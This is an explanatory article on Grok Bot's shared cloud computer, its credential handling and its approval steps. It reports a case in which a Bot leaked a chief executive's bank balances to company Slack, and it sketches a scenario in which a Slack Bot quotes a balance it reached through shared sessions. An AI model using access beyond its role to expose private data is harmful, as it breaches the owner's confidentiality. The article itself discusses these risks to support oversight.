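# Grok Bot's cloud computer and its requests for human approval

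## What Grok Bot is and how it works on a computer

Grok Bot is an assistant made of several AI agents, called Bots. SpaceXAI, the artificial intelligence division of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, launched it on 11 August 2026 with Cursor, a company best known for an AI coding tool. It is separate from Grok, SpaceXAI's chat app. Each Bot has a name, a role, its own conversation with the user and a memory of earlier work. The user writes to a Bot as they would to a colleague, and the Bot does the task on a cloud computer, a machine in a data centre that keeps running when the user's laptop is shut. On that computer, the Bot can open websites, edit files and sign in to services as the user. It stops for human approval only at certain actions, and the user does not choose all of them.

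### The companies and the launch

Grok Bot's maker changed its name twice in 2026, so documents written a few months apart use different names for it. SpaceX acquired xAI, Musk's AI company, in February, and xAI became SpaceXAI on 6 July, according to Engadget's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026). Chu's *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* (2026) reports that by 4 October Musk had said SpaceXAI would become SpaceXSI, after President Trump called for a shift to the term "Super Intelligence". On 10 October Musk posted a screenshot showing the official account under its new name, SpaceX Super Intelligence, according to *SpaceXAI官方账号更名* (2026), a brief from the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻. Grok Bot's documentation used SpaceXSI by November.

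Cursor had worked with SpaceXAI on training models since April. Three days after the launch, Cursor (2026) announced that SpaceX had completed its purchase of the company. Moon (2026) reported in *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor* that the deal was worth $60 billion. Grok Bot users generally sign in with a Cursor account and the work runs in Cursor's cloud, but both companies publish documentation for the product.

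SpaceXAI's launch post, *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026), promised agents that finish whole jobs and "only come back when something needs your approval". They would work around the clock, pass tasks to one another and learn a procedure by following along as the user did it. Grok Bot began as an internal prototype, and the post described how staff used it. A sales Bot put notes from call transcripts into the customer database and drafted follow-up messages. An operations Bot assigned desks to new employees and processed invoices that arrived in Gmail. An engineering Bot reproduced a software fault, filed a ticket and assigned the repair to a second Bot. Some employees ran several Bots at once, with a "chief of staff" Bot managing the others.

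The post also quoted employees on how much they checked. One, in operations, had checked every 15 minutes at first and then stopped. Another, in sales, valued the product because it worked "without me verifying and reviewing". Companies choose such quotations to sell products, so these are not evidence that the Bots were reliable enough to be left alone. They do indicate that the makers were encouraging users to check less over time.

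The company's own support team was more careful at first. According to an account dated 22 September (SpaceXSI, 2026), the team initially let Grok Bot write only internal notes and required human approval for every write action, meaning any action that changes data. As results improved, the team added a recorded trace and an evaluation to each run so that staff could find where a run had gone wrong. SpaceXSI, which sells Grok Bot, says it absorbed a 175% rise in support tickets with no new hires. The order of the steps is probably more useful to others than that figure, because the team had tight approval and good records in place before it relied on the results.

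SpaceXAI's handling of customer data had drawn criticism shortly before. In July a security researcher found that Grok Build, the company's coding agent, was uploading far more of customers' code than its tasks required, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026). SpaceXAI promised to delete all user data uploaded by then. Grok Build is a different product, so this does not show a fault in Grok Bot, but Grok Bot also needs to store its users' data in the cloud.

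At first, only subscribers to the top individual plans and Cursor's premium team plan could use the beta, on desktop computers and iPhones. Prices started at $120 a month at launch, according to Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok Bot work assistant*. Large organisations joined a waitlist, and GadgetBond's *Grok Bot is now available for enterprise customers* (2026) reported that they could get it by early September. As of 12 November, according to SpaceXSI's *Frequently asked questions*, most paid individual and team plans included Grok Bot, but companies on Cursor's Enterprise plan needed an administrator to turn it on. By then, cheaper plans also included it, with a weekly usage allowance and the option of paying for more. Users could reach their Bots through apps for macOS, Windows, Linux, iPhone and Android, or through X's chat service.

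### How an agent operates a computer

A language model takes in text or images and produces text. In a chatbot, that text goes to the user. An AI agent is a language model inside a program that treats some of the model's output as instructions. If the model produces a command, the program runs it and gives the result back to the model, which produces the next command. This repeats until the model outputs a message that the task is complete or something stops the process. A single request can lead to dozens of actions the user didn't specify.

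Computer use is the form of this in which the instructions are movements of a mouse and strokes on a keyboard. It generally runs as a loop:

1. The program captures an image of the screen and gives it to the model, along with the task and a record of the steps so far.
2. The model chooses one action, such as a click at a certain position or a line of text to type.
3. The program performs that action on the computer.
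4. The program captures the screen again, and the model uses the new image to choose the next action.

The fourth step lets the agent recover from surprises. If a cookie notice covers the button, the click has no effect, but the next image still shows the notice, so the model can close it and try again. Errors can also go unnoticed at this step. A model that misreads a date on the screen will type the wrong date, and if it then reads the filled form as correct, everything it does afterward will rely on that wrong date.

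Cursor's *Grok Bot for Teams and Enterprise* describes the product as a computer-use agent that operates applications, browsers and development environments. The user can watch the Bot click and type in a live preview of its screen, or close the preview while the Bot keeps working. Each Bot can run one computer-use task at a time, but several Bots can work at once because each has its own screen.

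All of a user's Bots share one cloud computer, which belongs to the user's account. An early article, The Next Web's *SpaceXAI launches Grok Bot as the agent race moves to office work*, instead described agents "running on their own machines".

Users cannot choose the model that drives the loop. SpaceXSI explained in November that Grok Bot selects a model for each task, either from SpaceXSI or from an outside provider, and does not display which. The model can change from one request to the next, so a Bot that handled a job well last week may run on a different model today, which matters to anyone who judges a Bot by its record. A company's restrictions on the models its staff use in Cursor do not apply to Grok Bot.

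### Connected apps and the browser

A Bot can use some online services without the screen. Many services accept a defined set of requests from other programs, and Grok Bot sends these requests through what it calls connected apps. With Gmail connected, a Bot can search the mailbox, read a message, draft or send a reply and apply a label without opening the Gmail website. Because it receives data directly, it doesn't have to interpret a picture of the page or find buttons that may move in a redesign. SpaceXSI's *Use the computer and apps* describes connected apps, where they exist, as more reliable than clicking through a website.

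An app can do only what its developers built into it. The Google Calendar app can create a meeting, but it cannot change the waiting-room setting of the attached video call. The app for Power BI, Microsoft's reporting tool, is read-only. Many services have no app. A supplier's ordering portal or a company's old expenses system, for example, may have been built only for people using a browser. To complete a job that involves one of these, a Bot has to use the service the way people do. Cursor's *Introducing Grok Bot* says that the Bot uses connectors where available and "computer use everywhere else".

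A website opened in the Bot's browser may block automated visitors, refuse traffic from cloud computers, or present a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from programs. SpaceXSI says a Bot should hand such steps to the user and not try to get around them.

A supervisor can more easily tell what Grok Bot is about to do when it uses a connected app than when it clicks through a website. The effect of a request to send a given text to a given address is fairly clear, but a supervisor has to look at the surrounding page to know what clicking a button marked "Continue" will do. Grok Bot can also reach the same service either way, so an administrator who blocks a connected app has not blocked the service's website. Blocking the website takes network controls that only the Enterprise plan includes, according to SpaceXSI.

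### One invoice, from message to finished record

A run might go as follows for an office manager who receives a supplier's invoice by email and keeps the accounts on a website that has no connected app.

1. **The request.** The manager writes to a Bot: find today's invoice from the paper supplier, enter it in the accounts, and ask me before you submit it. The last clause is already a piece of supervision. In SpaceXSI's *Approvals, security, and privacy*, updated on 23 November 2026, the company advises users to state which actions a Bot may take and where it must stop.

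2. **The email.** The Bot searches Gmail through the connected app and reads the invoice. If the manager has never connected Gmail, a card in the chat asks for a sign-in first.

3. **The sign-in.** The Bot opens the accounting website in the browser. If an earlier session is still active, it goes straight in. If not, it uses a saved login or asks for one through a form. For steps such as a passkey or a CAPTCHA it cannot get past, it asks the manager to take control of the computer and complete the step by hand, which is called a takeover.

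4. **The entry.** Now the loop runs. The Bot clicks on the button for a new bill, types the supplier's name, the amount and the due date, and checks the filled form against the invoice. Nobody has to watch.

5. **The submission.** The Bot is ready to submit, and the manager has told it to ask. Apart from that instruction, Auto Review, a check by a separate AI model, can let an action run or send it to a person. When it sends the action to a person, an approval card appears in the chat. The card shows the proposed operation and its inputs, and the Bot waits until the manager allows or denies it.

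6. **The report.** Once the manager agrees, the Bot submits the bill, looks for the website's confirmation and writes in the chat that the job is finished. The manager can open the accounts and compare the entry with the invoice.

A person may be involved when Gmail is connected, at the sign-in, during a takeover and at the submission, but quite possibly at none of these points. SpaceXSI states that most actions run on their own. If Gmail had already been connected, the accounting session had still been active and the manager had not told Grok Bot to ask, Auto Review might have let the submission through. The manager would then only have written the first message and perhaps read the final report.

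The Bot also asks for approval late in the job. When the card appears, the Bot has already read the email, signed in to the accounts and filled in the form. Denying the card stops the submission but does not undo those steps, because approval covers only the proposed action.

If invoices arrive every week, the manager can turn the job into a routine. A routine assigns a task to one Bot and sets when it runs, either on a schedule or, for some services, after an event such as an email arriving. The work then starts without a new request, so a card may appear when nobody is there to read it. SpaceXSI recommends trying the procedure on one real task before making it a routine.

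A supervisor has the most influence before the first approval card appears, when deciding which files and sign-ins to put on the shared computer and which logins, connected apps and payment cards the Bots may use. The supervisor also sets written rules about when a Bot must stop, and answers the cards that those rules and Auto Review produce. The supervisor can then consider leaving a Bot to work unattended or in a group with others, but still has to watch the work, stop it when necessary and reconstruct afterwards what the Bot did. Hostile web pages and messages can interfere with any of this, so protecting against them is a separate task. The value of the approvals depends on whether a person or a model is the better judge of a risky action, which also affects how much oversight the design actually leaves to people.

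## Deciding what to put on the shared computer

A supervisor's first decision is which files and signed-in websites to put on the cloud computer. All of one user's Bots share that computer, so whatever the user puts there for one Bot is available to the rest. For example, if a user signs in to the company's bank account for one Bot and to Slack, a workplace chat service, for another, the Slack Bot can also reach the bank account.

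### Where the idea of one computer per Bot came from

Some of the first reports described separate computers instead of a shared one. The Next Web referred to agents on their own machines, and eWeek's *SpaceXAI's Grok Bot Runs Workplace Tasks on Its Own Cloud Computer* (2026), published the day after the launch, reported that each Grok Bot gets a computer in the cloud.

The makers' wording made it easy to think that each Bot had its own computer. SpaceXAI's launch post had the sentence "Bots have their own computer" near the top, which could mean one computer each or one for the group, and "Bots share a computer of their own in the cloud" only further down. The documentation was more confusing. On launch day, its overview page, SpaceXAI's *Grok Bot*, included the line "Each Bot runs on a persistent cloud VM" (a VM, or virtual machine, is a computer simulated in software) but also had a section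 headed "Bots share one computer". According to the launch announcement on Cursor's forum, the clearest of the three sources, the computer belongs to the account, and users should treat any login or file on it as available to all their Bots.

SpaceXAI later edited the launch post. The version that *Grok Bot* (Tsai, 2026) quoted on 28 September lists cheaper plans that the original left out. But the sentence about sharing was already there on 11 August, next to the original list of plans, so the company did not add it later to correct the press reports, which were wrong when they appeared. eWeek also wrote that SpaceXAI had published no documentation on approval policies for the Bots. However, *xAI Docs release notes* (Tech Dev Notes, 2026), a log of changes to the company's documentation, shows that a page on approvals, security and privacy went up on launch day. eWeek was probably working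 from the launch post alone.

SpaceXAI was still using the ambiguous phrase "a computer of the Bot's own" on 3 September, in *Designing Grok Bot for a world of persistent agents* (2026). By 7 November the company had removed the line about each Bot's VM from the overview page, and its *Grok Bot* told readers that their Bots share a computer.

### One virtual machine per user

A data centre runs many customers' work on the same physical machines. To keep that work separate, Grok Bot uses Firecracker, open-source software from Amazon that runs small virtual machines called microVMs. As of 12 November 2026, according to SpaceXAI's *Grok Bot for teams and enterprises*, each user gets a dedicated microVM with its own kernel, memory and virtual devices.

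The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls which programs can read which files and memory. Many cloud services use containers, a cheaper arrangement in which customers have separate files but share one kernel. A flaw in that kernel can let one customer's program reach another customer's data. Each microVM has its own kernel, so a program that takes over the kernel controls only that machine, which has separate memory and its own simulated disk and network card. To get further, the program would have to break through Firecracker or the hardware beneath it, which is much harder. SpaceXAI's claim that one user cannot reach another user's computer therefore rests on a strong design.

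By default, Bots can also run commands as root, the administrator account, which can install software, change system settings and read any file on the machine. In November, only an administrator on the Enterprise plan could turn this off, and computers already in use picked up the change after a restart. Root access doesn't extend beyond the microVM, so it poses little danger to other users. Inside the microVM, though, changing a folder's permissions can't keep a Bot out of it. In principle, a Bot with root could also stop security software that a company had installed. Turning root off makes that harder, but the Bots still share their files.

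The microVM separates one person's work from another's, but not the different kinds of work that one person does. Each person has one computer for all their teams, so a consultant who has joined two clients' Cursor teams does both clients' work on the same machine. Cursor treats mixing teams' work as a risk in at least one case. Enterprise administrators can store secrets, such as licence keys, for the scripts that set up their staff's computers. If a computer takes its setup from two or more teams, Cursor sends it none of those teams' secrets.

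The computers also run in the United States, and SpaceXAI's *Grok Bot security FAQ* rules out running Grok Bot on a company's own servers. A company that has promised a client that it will keep records inside the European Union would have to leave those records off the computer.

### What the Bots share

SpaceXSI's documentation of 12 November lists what every Bot on an account has in common on the computer:

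- **Files.** Any Bot can open what another Bot saved.
- **Browser sessions.** When someone signs in to a website, the site leaves a small piece of data called a cookie in the browser and uses it to recognise that browser on later visits. All the Bots share these cookies, so if one Bot is signed in to the bank, they all are.
- **Command-line credentials.** These are the keys that let typed commands reach other systems, such as a company's code or its cloud storage.

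The Bots' separate screens don't restrict access. Cursor keeps the access keys for connected apps on its own servers rather than on the computer, but the connections belong to the account, so every Bot can use them too.

Each Bot has its own role, conversations and memory, which are mostly kept outside the shared computer. According to SpaceXAI's *Create and manage Bots*, also updated on 12 November, a Bot's memory holds preferences, standing rules and a dated log of past work. All the Bots share a few facts, such as the user's name and time zone.

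This separation helps a Bot stick to its job, but it's a poor way to keep information secret. SpaceXSI tells users, "Do not use separate Bots as a security boundary." Bots can pass information to one another through direct messages, group chats and files. In a group chat, a Bot can use what its owner told it in private, and everyone in the group can read the result. A Bot's role is also only an instruction. A Bot whose job is to write Slack messages has no particular reason to open the company's accounts, but the computer won't stop it if the browser is signed in to them.

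The makers accept this exposure because sharing lets one Bot hand work to another without any new setup. Suppose one Bot downloads the week's sales figures, a second uses them to draft an advertising campaign, and a third checks the draft against the figures. On a shared computer, the second and third Bots can open the files they need. If each Bot had its own computer, someone would have to arrange every transfer, and each Bot that needed the customer database would have to sign in separately, perhaps with a new code from the user's phone each time.

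SpaceXSI divides its own accounting in much this way, though with Team Bots, which several colleagues can talk to. *Building an accounting team with Grok Bot* (Bains, Smerdon and Jenks, 2026) describes five of them. One checks contracts and sets up customer accounts, and another verifies the contract details and generates invoices. Bots can split a job like that only if information moves easily between them.

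### What stays on the computer, and for how long

When nobody is using the computer, it hibernates, which means it stops running but keeps its disk. Files and signed-in sessions can therefore stay there for weeks after the task they were used for is finished. The table shows what each event does to these files and sessions. The last row is based on Cursor's *Delete your Grok Bot account*, and the other rows are based on the November documentation.

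| Event | Files and sign-ins | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| The computer hibernates | Stay | Nothing |
| Update to Grok Bot's software | Stay | Nothing |
| Update that replaces the computer | Stay | Installed programs |
| Recover or Reset | Saved ones return | Installed programs, and possibly very recent changes |
| The user deletes a Bot | Stay | That Bot's conversations, memory, routines and attachments |
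| An administrator terminates the computer | Stay | Work in progress |
| An administrator deletes the computer | Go | Everything on the computer |
| The user deletes their Cursor account | Go within 30 days | All Bots, chats and connected apps as well |

Reset is the control people are most likely to misunderstand. In Grok Bot, it builds a new computer and puts the saved files and logins back on it, whereas a factory reset on a phone or laptop wipes the device. Reset is meant for repairing a computer that has stopped responding, and someone who uses it to remove a bank session may well find the session still there.

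Deleting a Bot is similarly misleading. It permanently erases the Bot's memory, including facts it saved for the other Bots, but the spreadsheets it made and its website sign-ins stay on the computer for the other Bots to use. If a manager deletes the payroll Bot at the end of a project, the remaining Bots can still open the payroll files, even though none of them has a reason to.

Deleted files usually come back. Grok Bot keeps a durable copy of the computer's synced data, and Cursor explains that reopening the computer restores files from that copy. This is meant to help people who delete something by accident, but anyone who removes a bank statement on purpose should check that it is still gone after the computer next restarts.

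Sign-ins persist less predictably than files. According to the documentation, logins survive an update, but according to the security FAQ, sessions can drop when Grok Bot recreates the computer. Many websites also end sessions after a time. A supervisor therefore can't assume that a session will still be active when a later task needs it, or that it will have ended by a particular day.

To take a project off the computer, SpaceXSI recommends that the user:

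1. pause or delete its routines
2. sign out of its websites
3. remove its connected apps and cancel their permission in the service itself
4. delete its sensitive files from the shared workspace, the folder where Bots keep their project files
5. hide or delete any Bots that are no longer needed.

Starting with the routines makes sense, because an active one could run during the clean-up and save a new copy of the file.

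Administrators on the Enterprise plan have stronger tools. According to Cursor's documentation of 31 October, an administrator could have Grok Bot terminate any computer whose Bots had received no message for 30 days, but this left the disk intact. By 12 November, the administrator could instead choose a period of 30 to 365 days, after which Grok Bot deletes the inactive computer and its files. Both settings were off by default. People on individual plans have to clean up by hand or delete their whole Cursor account, because they can't delete Grok Bot separately.

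### Which computer a Team Bot uses

Team Bots are an exception to the rule of one computer per user, because the computer they use depends on where the conversation happens. When a team member talks to a Team Bot privately, in the app or in a Slack direct message, the Bot usually works on that member's own computer. It asks before using the member's connected accounts. In Slack channels, threads and group chats, it works on a separate computer that belongs to the Bot.

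Colleagues cannot read each other's private chats with a Team Bot, and neither can the person who made it. But whatever the owner adds to the Bot, such as an app, a file or a secret key, works in every colleague's chat. If the owner attaches a price list that shows supplier discounts, anyone who can talk to the Bot can ask about the discounts. SpaceXSI advises owners to add only what they are happy for all of those people to use.

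Colleagues who use a Team Bot also take on a risk. Someone else chose its role and skills, but in a private chat it usually runs on the user's own computer, where their files are. They should think about what is on that computer before starting a conversation.

### The chief executive's bank balance

Ancell (2026), in *Grok Bot leaks CEO's bank data across company Slack*, reported that chief executive Shane Mac had connected Grok Bot to a bank account, and that in October 2026 it exposed his balances and spending to staff in the company's Slack. Ancell traces the leak to the agents sharing one cloud computer.

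A user's Bots can reach bank data if the user signs in to the bank's website in the shared browser or links the account as an app. Linking had just become easier when Ancell's article appeared. On 26 September, less than two weeks earlier, Musk promoted a new feature that links bank, card and investment accounts to Grok Bot, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok Bot's Finance Integration Puts AI Inside Your Bank and Brokerage* (2026). Either way, a Bot that posts in Slack can get at the figures. A user who has done both has to sign out of the website and disconnect the app to end that access, and neither step removes a message that colleagues have already read.

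The article's subheading, "He should've read the fine print," is partly fair, because the documentation had included a warning since launch day that all Bots can use any login on the computer. But the launch post opened with the news that Bots have their own computer, and the product presents each Bot as a colleague with a name, a face and a job. Someone who hires a bookkeeper and a press officer doesn't expect the press officer to have the bank password. The comparison with colleagues makes Grok Bot easy to learn, but it gives users the wrong idea of which Bots can use a login.

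### A bookkeeping Bot and a Slack Bot

Suppose the owner of a small design studio runs two personal Bots. Every Friday the bookkeeping Bot opens the bank's website, downloads the week's transactions and saves them as a spreadsheet in the shared workspace. The Slack Bot watches for messages that mention the owner and writes replies, which appear under the owner's name because the Slack app uses the owner's account. The owner wants the Slack Bot to have access to everything about the studio's projects but not to its bank balance. There are three ways to set this up.

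The simplest arrangement is to keep both Bots on one account and leave everything signed in. On Monday a colleague asks in a channel whether the studio can afford a new printer. The Slack Bot searches the workspace, finds the spreadsheet and replies that it can, quoting the balance. Nobody has attacked the computer, and both Bots have done roughly what they were set up to do. The owner might catch the reply if Grok Bot asks for approval before posting it, but most actions run without asking. This arrangement takes no extra money or effort, and the Bots can hand work to each other freely, but the Slack Bot has access to every statement and the bank session itself all week.

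The owner could instead sign out of the bank after each Friday's work, move the spreadsheet somewhere else and delete the copy in the workspace. This still costs no money and shortens the exposure from a week to perhaps half an hour. Some exposure remains because the Slack Bot may be working in the same browser at the same time as the bookkeeping Bot. The routine also takes up the owner's time, and forgetting it one Friday puts the studio back in the first arrangement. If the bank requires approval on a phone for each new sign-in, the owner has to be there every Friday, so the job can no longer run by itself.

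Signing out of the bank may not keep the Slack Bot out if the owner has saved the bank's password in Vault, Grok Bot's store for logins and cards. A Bot that reaches a sign-in page tries a saved login first, so the Slack Bot might be able to sign back in. The bookkeeping Bot also remembers its work and could share what it remembers if the Slack Bot asked.

The third way is to give the bookkeeping Bot its own Cursor user, which SpaceXAI recommends when a job needs its own computer and logins. The bookkeeping Bot then has a separate microVM, so the Slack Bot cannot open its files or use its browser sessions, even if someone forgets to sign out. *The Ultimate Guide to Grok Bot* (Beliūnas, 2026) put the cheapest access at $20 a month from late August, so a second user would cost about $240 a year.

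Using two accounts is also less convenient. The owner has to sign in to both and answer two sets of approval requests. An owner who uses the password manager 1Password can connect it to only one of the accounts at a time. The Bots can no longer hand files to each other, so if the Slack Bot needs confirmation that an invoice has been paid, the owner has to provide it. If the owner connects both accounts to the same online drive to fix this, and the bookkeeping Bot saves its spreadsheets there, the Slack Bot can read them again, which removes most of the benefit of the second subscription.

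A studio on a team plan could also make the Slack Bot a Team Bot. In channels, it would then work on its own computer, away from the owner's bank session and spreadsheets. It would still usually use the owner's computer when the owner wrote to it privately, so this protects against the printer question in the channel but not against problems in private chats.

The second user is probably worth $240 a year for a bank account or payroll, because it doesn't depend on anyone's memory. One shared account is fine for a project calendar that the whole studio can already see.

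## Giving a Bot logins, apps and payment cards

A Bot does much of its work in online services, using the accounts of the person it works for. An employer would normally create separate accounts for a human assistant, with their own passwords and limits. What a Bot can do depends on which logins, apps and cards its user gives it.

### Acting as the user

xAI's *Grok Bot security*, which the company, by then called SpaceXSI, updated on 23 November 2026, states that a Bot "has no identity or credentials of its own." A Bot acts as the signed-in user and can never have more access than that person. If the user can only view a spreadsheet in Google Sheets, the Bot can only view it too, but a Bot whose user can delete the company's customer list can also delete it unless an approval or a rule stops it.

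xAI presents this as an advantage for security teams, who have no extra machine accounts to manage and can trace every action to a named employee. There is one exception. A connected app that a team manages may use a team account or a service account, which is an account made for software. For everything else a name will be in the log, and it helps to know whose Bot was responsible. But an entry showing that an employee deleted a record at 14:05 doesn't tell an investigator whether the employee did it or one of their Bots did. For that, the investigator needs Grok Bot's own records.

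Whether a service can distinguish the Bot's actions from the user's depends on how the Bot got access. To connect Gmail, the user authorises an application called Grok, so Google can distinguish Grok's requests from the user's clicks. People who receive the messages have less evidence of whether the Bot or the user wrote them. As of 12 November, according to SpaceXSI, the Slack app posts as the user, and a draft that a Bot saves in Gmail keeps the user's signature.

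In the browser, Grok Bot uses a valid session belonging to the user. The network address is one clue that the Bot is acting rather than the user, because Grok Bot's computers reach the internet through a set of addresses that all its customers share. But some sites block traffic from cloud computers, so SpaceXSI lets users route the Bot's web traffic through their own desktop, which removes this clue. The service could still look for other signs of automation, such as the pace of the clicks, but its ordinary sign-in log would show the user at their usual address. On the Enterprise plan, an administrator can forbid this routing, which was available to staff by default according to the documentation of 31 October.

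A user can also claim one email address ending in mail.grokbot.com for all their Bots. A Bot can use it to write to people or sign up for services, and recipients can at least see where the message came from. On a Cursor team, an administrator has to turn this on first.

### Signing in to a website

If a website has a connected app, the Bot uses the app or offers to connect it. Otherwise, as of 23 November, it tries the following in order:

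1. **A login in Vault.** The model can see which logins the user has saved there, but not the passwords. Software fills the password into the page, and the user does nothing. Team Bots cannot use Vault.
2. **A connected password manager.** With 1Password, a card in the chat names the website. The user opens 1Password, chooses which logins to share and approves the request. 1Password fills them in, and the model does not see them.
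3. **A Secure Form.** The user types the login into a form in the chat. Software copies it to the page without showing it to the model.
4. **A takeover.** The user does the step by hand on the shared computer.

Vault and 1Password differ in how often the user must approve a login. *1Password will let you hand your data security over* (Dent, 2026) reported on 22 October that 1Password was opening its logins to AI agents, including Grok. In Grok Bot, the user approves each 1Password login once, and it then stays available in later chats unless 1Password withdraws it. Using a Vault login requires no approval. Grok Bot looks in Vault first, so someone who wants an approval request from 1Password for a particular website should not also save that login in Vault.

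Takeovers are for steps that can't be completed through a form. SpaceXSI lists single sign-on, in which one company account opens many work applications, and passkeys, which replace a password with a secret key held on a device. It also lists approvals on another device, QR codes, bank card verification and any site that explicitly requires a human.

Cursor's *Grok Bot How Tos*, as it stood on 2 November, describes how a user takes over the Bot's screen for single sign-on. The Bot opens the work application and shows a card marked "Action needed". The user chooses "Take over", signs in on the Bot's screen and chooses "I'm done", or skips the step. Fingerprints, face recognition and passkeys saved on the user's own laptop or phone don't work there, because the browser runs on a different computer. The user needs another method that the company permits, such as a password followed by an approval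 on a phone. On macOS and Windows, the Bot's browser can also use a hardware security key plugged into the user's desktop, and Grok Bot asks for approval every time.

Companies may have to change their own settings before this works. SpaceXAI published instructions on 2 September for two common sign-in systems, Okta and Microsoft Entra ID, according to Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs* (2026). xAI compares the process to setting up a new laptop. The employer's usual session limits apply, and if it revokes the employee's account, the sessions on the Bot's computer end too.

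Hiding a password from the model prevents it from accidentally repeating the password in a chat, saving it in a file or typing it into the wrong website. It also gives users less reason to paste passwords into the chat, which both companies warn against. But it doesn't limit what the Bot does after signing in. The Bot can still delete an invoice, for example, and every other Bot on the computer can use the same session.

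### Codes that arrive by email

Many websites also ask for a one-time code, so that a stolen password isn't enough to get in. SpaceXSI says a Bot can read an emailed code from a connected Gmail or Outlook account, or from the Bots' own inbox. The model has to see this code, but it doesn't have to see the password.

If the login is in Vault and Gmail is connected, a Bot can complete both parts of the check with nobody present, which is convenient for a task that runs at night. But the website can then no longer take the code as evidence that a person was there. SpaceXSI mentions asking for the user's agreement when a Bot signs up for a new service with its own address and collects the verification code, but mentions no such step for codes in a connected mailbox.

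A Bot that can read a user's mailbox could in principle get into accounts whose logins the user never saved, because many services send password-reset links by email. Grok Bot hands passkey and phone-approval steps to the user, so someone who wants to complete the second login check themselves can choose one of these where the website offers it.

### Why access tokens stay off the computer

To connect an app, a user signs in on the service's own page. The service then issues an access token, a string of characters that allows certain requests to the account without the password. Cursor stores this token on its servers. To send an email through Gmail, for example, the Bot passes the request to Cursor's servers, which use the token to make the request and return the result, but not the token, to the model.

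Anyone with a copy of a token can generally use it from any machine until it expires or the user cancels it. If the tokens were on the shared computer, any Bot could read them, as could a malicious program that a Bot had installed by mistake. Keeping them elsewhere prevents that kind of theft, but a Bot can still misuse the app itself, because Cursor's servers will attach the token even to a badly judged email.

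Browser sessions don't have this protection. The cookie that keeps a browser signed in works much like a token, and it is stored on the computer's disk. So a user who needs a Bot to read their mail is safer connecting the Gmail app than signing in to Gmail's website in the Bot's browser.

A Bot can find and install an app on request, and the user then only has to sign in. Bots can also add connectors that aren't in Grok Bot's catalogue, although as of 12 November Grok Bot asked for approval first if the connector was on a private network. A company's Google administrator may have to approve Grok before staff can connect their work accounts, though personal Gmail accounts don't need this approval. Microsoft can require similar administrator approval. Stripe, a payments company, ends each connection after a fixed time, so its users have to sign in again.

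### Using accounts with limited access

A Bot can do only what its account allows, so choosing a more limited account is one of the most dependable controls a supervisor has. A Bot using a view-only account cannot delete a file, even if it misunderstands its instructions and Auto Review approves the deletion. Giving a person or program only the access its task requires is called least privilege. Cursor advised users in September to sign the Bot's browser in to accounts "sized to the task", and SpaceXSI recommends starting with read-only tasks and drafts.

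The design studio's bookkeeping Bot only downloads transactions, so it doesn't need a login that can make payments. Many business banks let the owner add a second user who can see statements but can't move money. With that login on the shared computer, none of the Bots could make a mistaken transfer. They could still read balances, so this login wouldn't have prevented the leak of balances that Ancell reported.

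A separate account also makes it easier to tell what the Bot did. If the studio creates a user called "Studio Bot" in its accounting software, the software's log will show which entries the Bot made. But somebody has to set up the account, perhaps pay for it, change its password and close it when the job ends. xAI says companies avoid this work when Bots act as their users. The work is probably worthwhile for financial and customer records, where people may later dispute who changed what, but not for looking up train times.

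Connecting two accounts at the same service is a weaker measure. Some apps, including Notion, allow this, and the user can label one account "work" and the other "personal". The labels indicate which account a Bot should use for a task, but every Bot can still use both.

### How the human step shrank

In August, when Grok Bot was new, Cursor told users that they would sign in to websites themselves and that the agent wouldn't see the password. On 2 September, its documentation still had the Bot hand "login, two-factor authentication, and payment steps" to the user. On 23 October, a SpaceXSI page told users to take control of the computer for passwords, two-factor codes, CAPTCHAs and payment confirmations. The page also described a chat form that could fill in a login or a delivery address, so users already had less need to take over. On 25 October, xAI still told security reviewers that a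 Bot would hand over the computer "rather than typing credentials".

By 31 October, Cursor said the Bot filled in logins and cards from Vault, a password manager or a Secure Form "without seeing the values", and handed only steps such as single sign-on and passkeys to the user. The published account of who enters a password or pays for an order had changed within a week, less than three months after the launch, though the software may have changed earlier or more gradually.

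On 12 November, the security FAQ still said that the model didn't see saved payment cards. On 23 November, SpaceXSI wrote that a Bot chatting with its user in the Grok Bot app can read a saved card's number and security code, "so it can type them at checkout". The Bot also fills in the card without separate approval for each purchase. Either the product changed in those eleven days or the earlier statement was already wrong. A company that approved Grok Bot because of that statement should review its decision.

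The guidance on CAPTCHAs changed in the same direction. In October SpaceXSI listed CAPTCHAs among the steps for the user, but by 12 November it listed only those the Bot "couldn't get past", which implies that the Bot tries first. The FAQ with the same date still ruled out bypassing them.

There are good reasons to drop the takeover for passwords. It is slow, it stops overnight work, and it is weak oversight, because someone typing a password learns little about what the Bot will do next. But removing payment confirmations takes away a real decision, because the person sees the sum and the seller and can refuse. Banks, employers or websites imposed most of the steps that still needed a person in November, so Grok Bot's makers couldn't remove them by themselves.

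### Buying a printer with the card saved and unsaved

Suppose the studio's owner asks a Bot to order a printer for about $300. The login for the owner's account at an online shop is in Vault, and the owner has written no rules about purchases.

| Step | Card saved in Vault | Card not saved |
|---|---|---|
| The owner asks for the printer | Owner starts the job | Owner starts the job |
| The Bot signs in and fills the basket | No one has to act | No one has to act |
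| The shop asks for a card | The Bot fills it in without a separate approval | Owner must enter it in a Secure Form |
| Auto Review checks the order | Owner acts only if an approval card appears | Owner acts only if an approval card appears |
| The bank may check the card | Owner takes over if the bank asks | Owner takes over if the bank asks |

If the card is saved, a Bot may complete an ordinary purchase without involving the owner again after the request, though Auto Review or the bank may pause it for the owner. If the card isn't saved, the purchase will always pause for the owner once, and Auto Review or the bank may also pause it. In either case, the owner can interrupt if they happen to be watching the screen.

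If the Bot misreads the catalogue and chooses a $3,000 printer, an owner who has saved a card may first learn of it from the Bot's report or the bank statement. If no card is saved, the Bot asks the owner for the card number while the order is still in the basket. The form is for collecting card details, so it is sensible to check the total in the live preview before filling it in.

The guaranteed stop is easy to lose. The Secure Form has a box marked "Securely save to Bot's vault", and once it is ticked, the next purchase follows the left-hand column. Many shops also offer to save a card in the customer's account. If the shop has saved the card, the Bot can pay without Vault or the form, so the owner needs to remove the card from the shop as well.

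An Ask first rule for purchases would add a stop in both columns if Grok Bot recognises the click as a purchase. SpaceXSI advises people who want to approve every payment to leave the card out of Vault. This is more reliable because a Bot can't enter a card number it doesn't have.

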